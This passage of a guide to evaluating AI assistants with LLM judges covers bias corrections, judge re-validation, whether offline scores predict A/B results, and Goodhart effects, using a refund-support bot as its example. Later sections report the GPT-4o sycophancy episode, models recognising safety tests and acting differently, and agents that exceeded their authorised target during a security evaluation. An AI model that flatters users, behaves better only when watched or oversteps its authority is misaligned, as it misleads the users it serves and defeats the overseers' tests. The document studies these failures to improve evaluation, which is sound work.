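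Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the data to be scored and 25% to 75% in the labelled data. PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed, but Rogan-Gladen was not. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled replies are a random sample of all replies, and leave other cases to future work. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, since PPI++ is better when staff have just graded a random sample, and Rogan-Gladen is better when the labelled set is older or contains extra failures.

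But the simulation kept the judge's error rates constant, and they may vary in real data. Bad replies that customers complained about may be more obvious than the rest, in which case a judge tested on them would seem better at catching bad replies than it is.

### When the judge is kinder to one version

Grading 100 random replies is the better way to measure one version, but the next version needs another 100. The main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that it avoids this work by reusing the judge's error rates, but it depends on the judge erring at the same rates on both versions.

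Suppose the new version's bad replies sound more confident, so the judge misses more of them, while the true pass rate stays the same.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 70% | 40% |
| Judge's pass rate | 78% | 84% |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 80% | 90% |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 80% | 80% |

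The judge's scores show a 6-point improvement that doesn't exist, and the correction increases it to 10. Judging more replies would only make the team more certain of this false gain.

For each version, the judge's bias is the share of all replies that it wrongly passes minus the share that it wrongly fails:

$$b = (1-q_0)(1-\theta) - (1-q_1)\theta$$

The error in a comparison is the difference between the two biases, here +4 minus −2, or 6 points. Crayton (2026) uses this result in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* to argue that a judge's good overall score doesn't validate a comparison.

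*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting the judges' scores made them less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The two judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (*J* of 0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen (0.38 and 0.53), and their raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and neither interval included zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, nearly three times the true lead.

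Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between the two values of *J*, with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the team shouldn't share the error rates between models. An interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that sharing them is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals included zero and the models were almost tied, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. PPI++ also needs separate labels for each model. Fiedler shows that if the team reuses one model's labels for another, removing the bias turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

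Judges treat models differently partly because they share some of the models' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. The paper recommends measuring error rates separately for each pairing of judge and model. Two prompts for the same model usually differ less than two models do, but the difference can still matter.

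Crayton asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then tested different follow-up prompts. An automatic grader checked the answers for unsupported claims, and one follow-up seemed to produce 9.3 points more of them than a neutral one. When a second grader checked the answers to both follow-ups for the same 300 model-question pairs (50 questions per model), the difference fell to 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The study shows that the result depended on the grader, but it can't show which grader was right because the second was also an AI model.

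The shop can use the same design with staff as the second grader. Staff grade both versions' replies to the same 100 questions without knowing which version wrote which, and the team applies its usual paired methods to their verdicts to compare the versions. This takes 200 labels but doesn't assume anything about the judge. Testing the assumption itself would take far more labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between versions in how often a judge wrongly flags replies requires about 292 replies from each version that deserve no flag.

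If 200 labels are too many, staff can start with the questions where the judge's verdict changed between versions. This will reveal many false improvements, but it will miss a new fault if the judge passed both versions' answers.

### A five-step protocol

Norman and colleagues studied 21 judges and found that repeatable verdicts can be badly biased. They propose that a team run five checks before using a judge, and they designed these mainly for judges that choose between two replies.

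| Check | What the protocol asks for | How the shop can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for chance | Report kappa alongside raw agreement | Add sensitivity and specificity |
| Swap positions | Judge each pair in both orders and report the position bias | Do this for win rates |
| Repeat | Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing saved responses | Use the settings that the judge will have in practice |
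| Use a second benchmark | Test on at least two, one about preferences and one about correct answers | Use published results to choose which judges to try |
| Look for repeatable bias | If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 | Do this for win rates |

Switching off saved responses matters because a system that returns its stored answer will look perfectly repeatable. The limit of 0.10 is lenient, since it would let the first reply win almost 60% of comparisons.

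The protocol's biggest gap is that no step requires labels from the team's own product. A judge could do well on both benchmarks and still miss false promises about refunds. The shop should use these checks to rule out poor judges, and use its own test set to decide whether to trust the one it picks. If it tries many judges on that test set, the winner's score will be partly luck, so it should choose a judge using the development set and run only that judge on the test set.

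### When to check again

A judge's error rates apply only to the judge, rubric and version of the assistant used to measure them. How much of the old work the team can reuse depends on which of these changed.

| Change | Can the team reuse its old labels? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model or judge prompt | Yes | Run the new judge on the labelled replies and recalculate its error rates |
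| New rubric or refund policy | Only the replies, not the verdicts | Staff regrade the replies, then the team runs the judge again |
| New version of the assistant | Only if the judge's errors stay the same | Staff grade a random sample of the new replies |
| No known change | Yes | Run the judge on the labelled replies at regular intervals |

The last row is there because, as Norman and colleagues warn, providers sometimes update the models they host without telling customers. In a 2025 talk summarized by AI Engineer, a speaker named Sharma described a judge that began to give inconsistent verdicts on the same test case after its underlying model changed. The team had not set the model to a fixed version. Specifying an exact version in the settings usually prevents this, but providers eventually retire old versions.

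The regular check reruns the judge on replies that are already labelled, so it needs no new human work. Suppose the shop runs its judge twice on the same 100 labelled replies and two verdicts differ, which is ordinary random variation. If nine differ a month later, someone should find out whether the provider has updated the model, and recalculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity before using its scores again. This check won't reveal whether the judge has become worse at grading the assistant's newer replies, because the labelled replies are old. To detect that, staff have to keep grading some new replies, which they can take from the random conversations they already read for error analysis.

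## Do better scores mean better results for users?

Suppose the shop's cases are clear, it has measured its judge's errors, and a new version of the assistant passes more cases than the old one. The owner still can't tell from the suite score whether more customers will get their money back without having to chase it. The score is only a stand-in for that outcome, and it can be a poor one even with a good judge, because the judge can agree with staff on every reply while the staff grade something that makes no difference to customers.

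Medical researchers also use stand-ins, which they call surrogate endpoints. Survival takes years to measure, so a trial may measure something quicker, such as blood pressure. But a treatment can improve the stand-in and still harm patients. After a heart attack, people with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress those heartbeats. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these drugs with a placebo, two of them increased deaths, even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

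### Changes have to predict changes

Irregular heartbeats helped to predict which patients would die, but suppressing them didn't save lives. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) applies this distinction between predicting an outcome and improving it to AI products. A team that wants to release a new version because of its score needs evidence that changes in the score from one release to the next predict changes in the outcome. Schultzberg proves that even a very strong link between score and outcome across individual users doesn't guarantee this.

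At the shop, suppose 5% of customers who get a passing reply write again within a week, compared with 20% of those who get a failing one. With a pass rate of 80%, 8% of all customers write again. The failing replies may go mostly to customers whose refunds are stuck at the bank, because those cases are the hardest to explain. If these customers write again because their money is late, better explanations could raise the pass rate to 90%, but 8% of customers would still write again. That share would fall to 6.5% if the quality of the replies caused the whole difference between the two groups.

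### Past releases and their A/B tests

A team can find out by comparing past changes in the score with the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each customer to the old or the new version, and the team compares the two groups' results. Suppose the shop counts a customer as "resolved" if the refund is on record and the customer doesn't write about it again within a week. For each past release, the team lists the change in cases passed beside the change in customers counted as resolved.

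| Release | Change in cases passed, out of 60 | Change in customers resolved, in points (±1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the date the money will arrive | +6 | +1.8 |
| Uses a new model | +7 | +2.3 |
| Apologizes for the specific problem | +5 | 0.0 |
| Writes shorter replies | −2 | +0.9 |
| Finds orders by email address | +3 | +1.4 |
| Numbers the steps for a return | +4 | +0.4 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.35, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.90, so the score could be an excellent guide to user results or a misleading one. To be statistically significant, a correlation must exceed 0.81 with six releases, or 0.63 with ten.

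Most teams can't collect data on many more releases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the resolution rate from 92% to 93.5%, the shop needs about 4,700 customers in each group. If 5,000 customers a month ask about refunds, one test takes nearly two months, and testing six releases takes about a year.

The table is still useful for finding cases that don't predict the outcome. The third release passed five more cases because its apologies mentioned the broken goods, but this had no measurable effect on whether customers wrote again. If no other release changed the results on that question, leaving it out of the score raises the correlation from 0.35 to 0.70. Some of that rise is guaranteed, because the team removed the result that didn't fit. Only later releases can show whether the revised score predicts better. The shop may also keep the question because customers deserve a proper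 apology, as long as it doesn't expect the answer to predict repeat messages. Critical cases stay too, because a rare disaster hardly affects an average.

Counting how often the score got the direction right can be misleading. According to *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), published collections of A/B tests consist mostly of successes, so a judge that always prefers the changed version is right about 75% to 85% of the time. Most of the shop's releases also helped, so always predicting an improvement would look accurate.

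Mixing different kinds of change can also make a score look more predictive than it is. Suppose new models raise both the score and the outcome, while prompt edits do little to either. Across all these releases, the score and the outcome will be strongly correlated, even if the score doesn't distinguish good prompt edits from bad ones. Schultzberg gives an example in which the score explains none of the variation in outcomes within either of two groups, but 81% across the two groups combined. The team should decide which releases are comparable before it looks at the results.

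Noise has the opposite effect and makes real relationships look weaker. In Schultzberg's main example, a support assistant, changes in the score truly explain 60% of the variation in changes in the outcome, but a direct calculation would give only 24% because both measurements are noisy. Even if the team knew the true relationship exactly and accepted a 10% risk of releasing a change that didn't help, it could decide only 20% of changes on the score alone, releasing 14% and rejecting 6%. It would have to run A/B tests on the other 80%. When simulated teams estimated the relationship from 100 past releases and aimed for a 5% error rate, one in five exceeded it.

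Six releases are too few to justify replacing A/B tests with the suite. The shop can still use the suite to reject versions that fail and to choose which of the rest to test on customers.

### Published comparisons of scores and live results

The most discouraging evidence comes from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compared five offline tests with the results of 20 A/B experiments. It found no statistically significant correlation between any offline score and any live measure after correcting for the number of comparisons. Higher scores on one test were associated with more accepted suggestions, but more strongly with more dismissed ones, so the test may have partly measured how often the model made suggestions.

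The final model completed several lines of code with 82.3% accuracy in the offline test, compared with 75.9% for its predecessor. But in live use, programmers dismissed 12% more suggestions per person and kept 13% less of the suggested text after 30 seconds. The two comparisons weren't quite the same, because the live product had paired the old model with a separate completion model that the offline test left out. After the team also changed how the editor displayed suggestions, dismissals were 10% lower than with the old system, although this could be chance given how many measures the team checked. An offline test of the model alone can't detect the effects of the surrounding software.

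These 20 experiments are weak evidence that offline tests never work. The developers mainly wanted to match the existing product, so many of the differences were small, and each correlation used only eight to ten experiments.

Evidence from customer support at Nubank, a financial company with over 100 million users, is more hopeful. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested about ten versions of an assistant that answers questions about card deliveries. The two best versions had failure rates on the offline checks 20 to 25 percentage points lower than the original's, and customer satisfaction rose by 37 points. A version with hardly any offline improvement had almost no effect on satisfaction.

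Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't give a figure. They also used the offline scores to exclude unpromising versions, so nobody knows whether those versions would have done badly with customers. The versions also differed a lot. The original could only search help pages and transfer people to staff, while later ones could track a card and order a replacement. Almost any sensible test would detect that improvement, but the same checks might not detect a difference between two wordings of a prompt.

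The largest comparison is Meta's *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a person would return to an AI assistant within six hours. They used it to score each new version's replies to the same 4,832 examples, then compared the scores with people's engagement over seven days in A/B tests. They also built a calibrated score from the classifier's score and three other facts known before the test, including whether the new model was more or less capable than the old one.

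They fixed the formula and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments.

| | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a clear rise or fall | 72 | 75 |
| Live result agreed | 24 | 58 |
| Live result went the other way | 31 | 0 |
| Live result was inconclusive | 17 | 17 |

All 31 reversals came from comparisons between models of different capability. Among models of equal capability, the raw score was right in 23 of 40 predictions and the calibrated score in 25 of 42, so calibration made no clear difference. A shop that edits a prompt is making this second kind of comparison. Li and colleagues also checked five other evaluators that Meta was using, on a separate set of 157 comparisons. For each of the five, at most 45% of predictions matched a significant live result, compared with 73% for the calibrated score.

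A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. Schultzberg had a model judge rate how clearly headlines from 183 past experiments on the website Upworthy told readers what an article contained. Changes in this rating explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. A clear headline may tell readers enough that they have no reason to click, so the judge could have rated clarity accurately even though its ratings barely predicted clicks.

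*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a five-week A/B test with tens of millions of members of a video service. Showing members explanations that a judge had approved led to 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to watch, compared with showing no explanations. That comparison is enough if a team only needs to know whether the feature is worth having, but it doesn't show that explanations with better scores help more.

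### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Within days, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and on 2 May it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

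The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user. It also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, so training made the model more likely to write the kinds of replies people rated highly. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

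| Evidence | What it showed | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good results, including on behaviour | None of the tests for approving releases tracked sycophancy |
| A/B tests | The small group who tried the update seemed to like it | The measures lacked enough detail to reveal sycophancy |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | People can favour agreeable replies | OpenAI used these ratings in both training and A/B testing |
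| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly "off" | They worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

The third row matters because a model trained to earn approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval. The A/B test was therefore not an independent check on the new reward signal.

The update had scored well, but some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

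OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and long-term satisfaction, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. In September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over deception.

We don't know how often OpenAI's expert testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and a company that stopped every update its testers doubted might never release anything. It would be more practical to delay the release while someone turns the doubt into a test. In this case, the testers could have collected conversations in which a user proposed something unwise, and checked whether the new model agreed more often than the old one.

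#### Approval is also a stand-in

An A/B test with real users may still not measure what is good for them. Ratings collected at the end of the chat would favour an assistant that falsely confirms refunds, as the graders did in the 300 side-by-side comparisons.

Return visits have a similar problem. Li and colleagues point out that someone may come back because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't, and that "engagement is not user welfare". Satisfaction scores can also mislead, because an assistant can improve its score by passing difficult or frustrated customers to human staff, as Gupta and colleagues note.

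The shop should therefore wait until the refund is due before measuring the outcome. It should check the refund record as well as the customer's behaviour, because a customer who doesn't write again may have given up rather than been paid.

### How a score stops predicting

A score that tracks results for users can stop tracking them once a team tries to raise it, which people often call Goodhart's law. Suppose the assistant gives an arrival date only after it has found a refund on record. Replies with a date then usually go to customers who will get their money. If a test case checks only for a date, an engineer can raise the pass rate by telling the assistant always to give one. The assistant will then promise a date even when the refund has failed, leaving more customers waiting for money that isn't coming.

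A team can also raise the score without changing the product. Fortune (2026) describes "benchmaxxing", in which AI developers rerun evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card for GPT-6 Astra didn't give the number of items in its internal hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't calculate how much of a gain might be luck. The shop can avoid the problem by deciding on the settings and number of trials before it runs the suite, and reporting every run.

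The questions customers ask also change while the suite stays the same. Suppose the assistant answers 90% of the usual questions correctly. The shop then introduces gift cards, which soon account for 20% of questions, and the assistant gets only half of those right. The live pass rate falls to 82%, but a suite with no gift-card questions still shows 90%. Comparing the mix of topics in the suite with last month's conversations would reveal the missing topic, and error analysis can supply new test cases.

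A suite's results can differ from those in real use even when the questions are identical. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared answers from ordinary offline tests with answers to the same questions in real users' personalized accounts. The results differed on every dimension the researchers measured. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. If the shop's assistant remembers earlier conversations, some of its test cases need to include them.

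A team that releases versions based on scores alone may not notice when the scores stop predicting results for users, because it no longer measures those results. Schultzberg recommends testing a random share of the releases that would otherwise skip an A/B test. The selection must be random because a team that tests only the versions it doubts will learn nothing about the ones it trusts.

### When a model recognizes the test

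A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (Gülen, 2025) describes how Anthropic's model recognized a test of whether it would go along with a user's political views. The evaluators called the scenario "somewhat clumsy". If a model disagrees with a user because it has recognized such a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will respond to a real user.

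Researchers can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had a limited effect on deception. So a test can accurately reflect one kind of behaviour while making another look better than it is.

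OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show why this makes good scores hard to interpret. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reported that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. In a later addition to the system card, however, OpenAI said that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider the result alongside the findings on test recognition.

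The shop's assistant is unlikely to deceive its testers deliberately, but it might be more careful with a customer called "Test User" whose order number is 12345. Using realistic details in the test cases helps, and so does replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The shop could check how realistic its cases are by mixing its test transcripts with real ones and asking a model to tell them apart.

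### What live evidence can detect

After release, the shop has four sources of evidence that don't depend on its suite. Anthropic compares their strengths and weaknesses, and the table shows how each applies to a version that wrongly confirms refunds to 2% of customers.

| Method | What it detects best | What it tends to miss | The false refund confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Known failures, errors and sudden changes across all traffic | Failures that nobody wrote a check for | A program that compares replies with refund records can find them the same day |
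| User feedback | Problems that the team didn't anticipate | Problems that users don't notice or report | Complaints arrive days later, when the money doesn't |
| A/B tests | The average effect of a change on what customers do | Rare harms, slow effects and the reasons for a difference | If half of those customers write again within a week, the rate rises by one point, which is within the margin of error |
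| Transcript review | Subtle faults and their causes | Rare failures, and false claims that sound right | A sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including one, but the reader must check the records to notice it |

An A/B test can show a small average effect even when the new version has a failure serious enough to justify withdrawing it. The team should therefore count critical failures separately in each group and stop the test if they find one.

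User feedback needs similar care because the people who rate replies are not a random sample, and complaints are more often about severe problems. A rise in complaints is a good reason to read transcripts, but complaints may fall just because the shop has moved the feedback button.

Reviewers can supplement random samples of transcripts with ones chosen by score. In *Building eval systems that improve your AI product* (2025), Husain and Shankar suggest sorting transcripts by a ready-made score, such as one for "hallucination", and reading those with the highest and lowest values. The score doesn't need to be accurate for this, because a person decides what went wrong.

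The shop can match the method to the size of the change. For a reworded greeting, the suite and a week of monitoring may be enough. For a new model, the shop should run an A/B test and have staff read transcripts from both groups while it runs. If the new version gets better numbers but the staff dislike its transcripts, the shop should find out why before releasing it to everyone.
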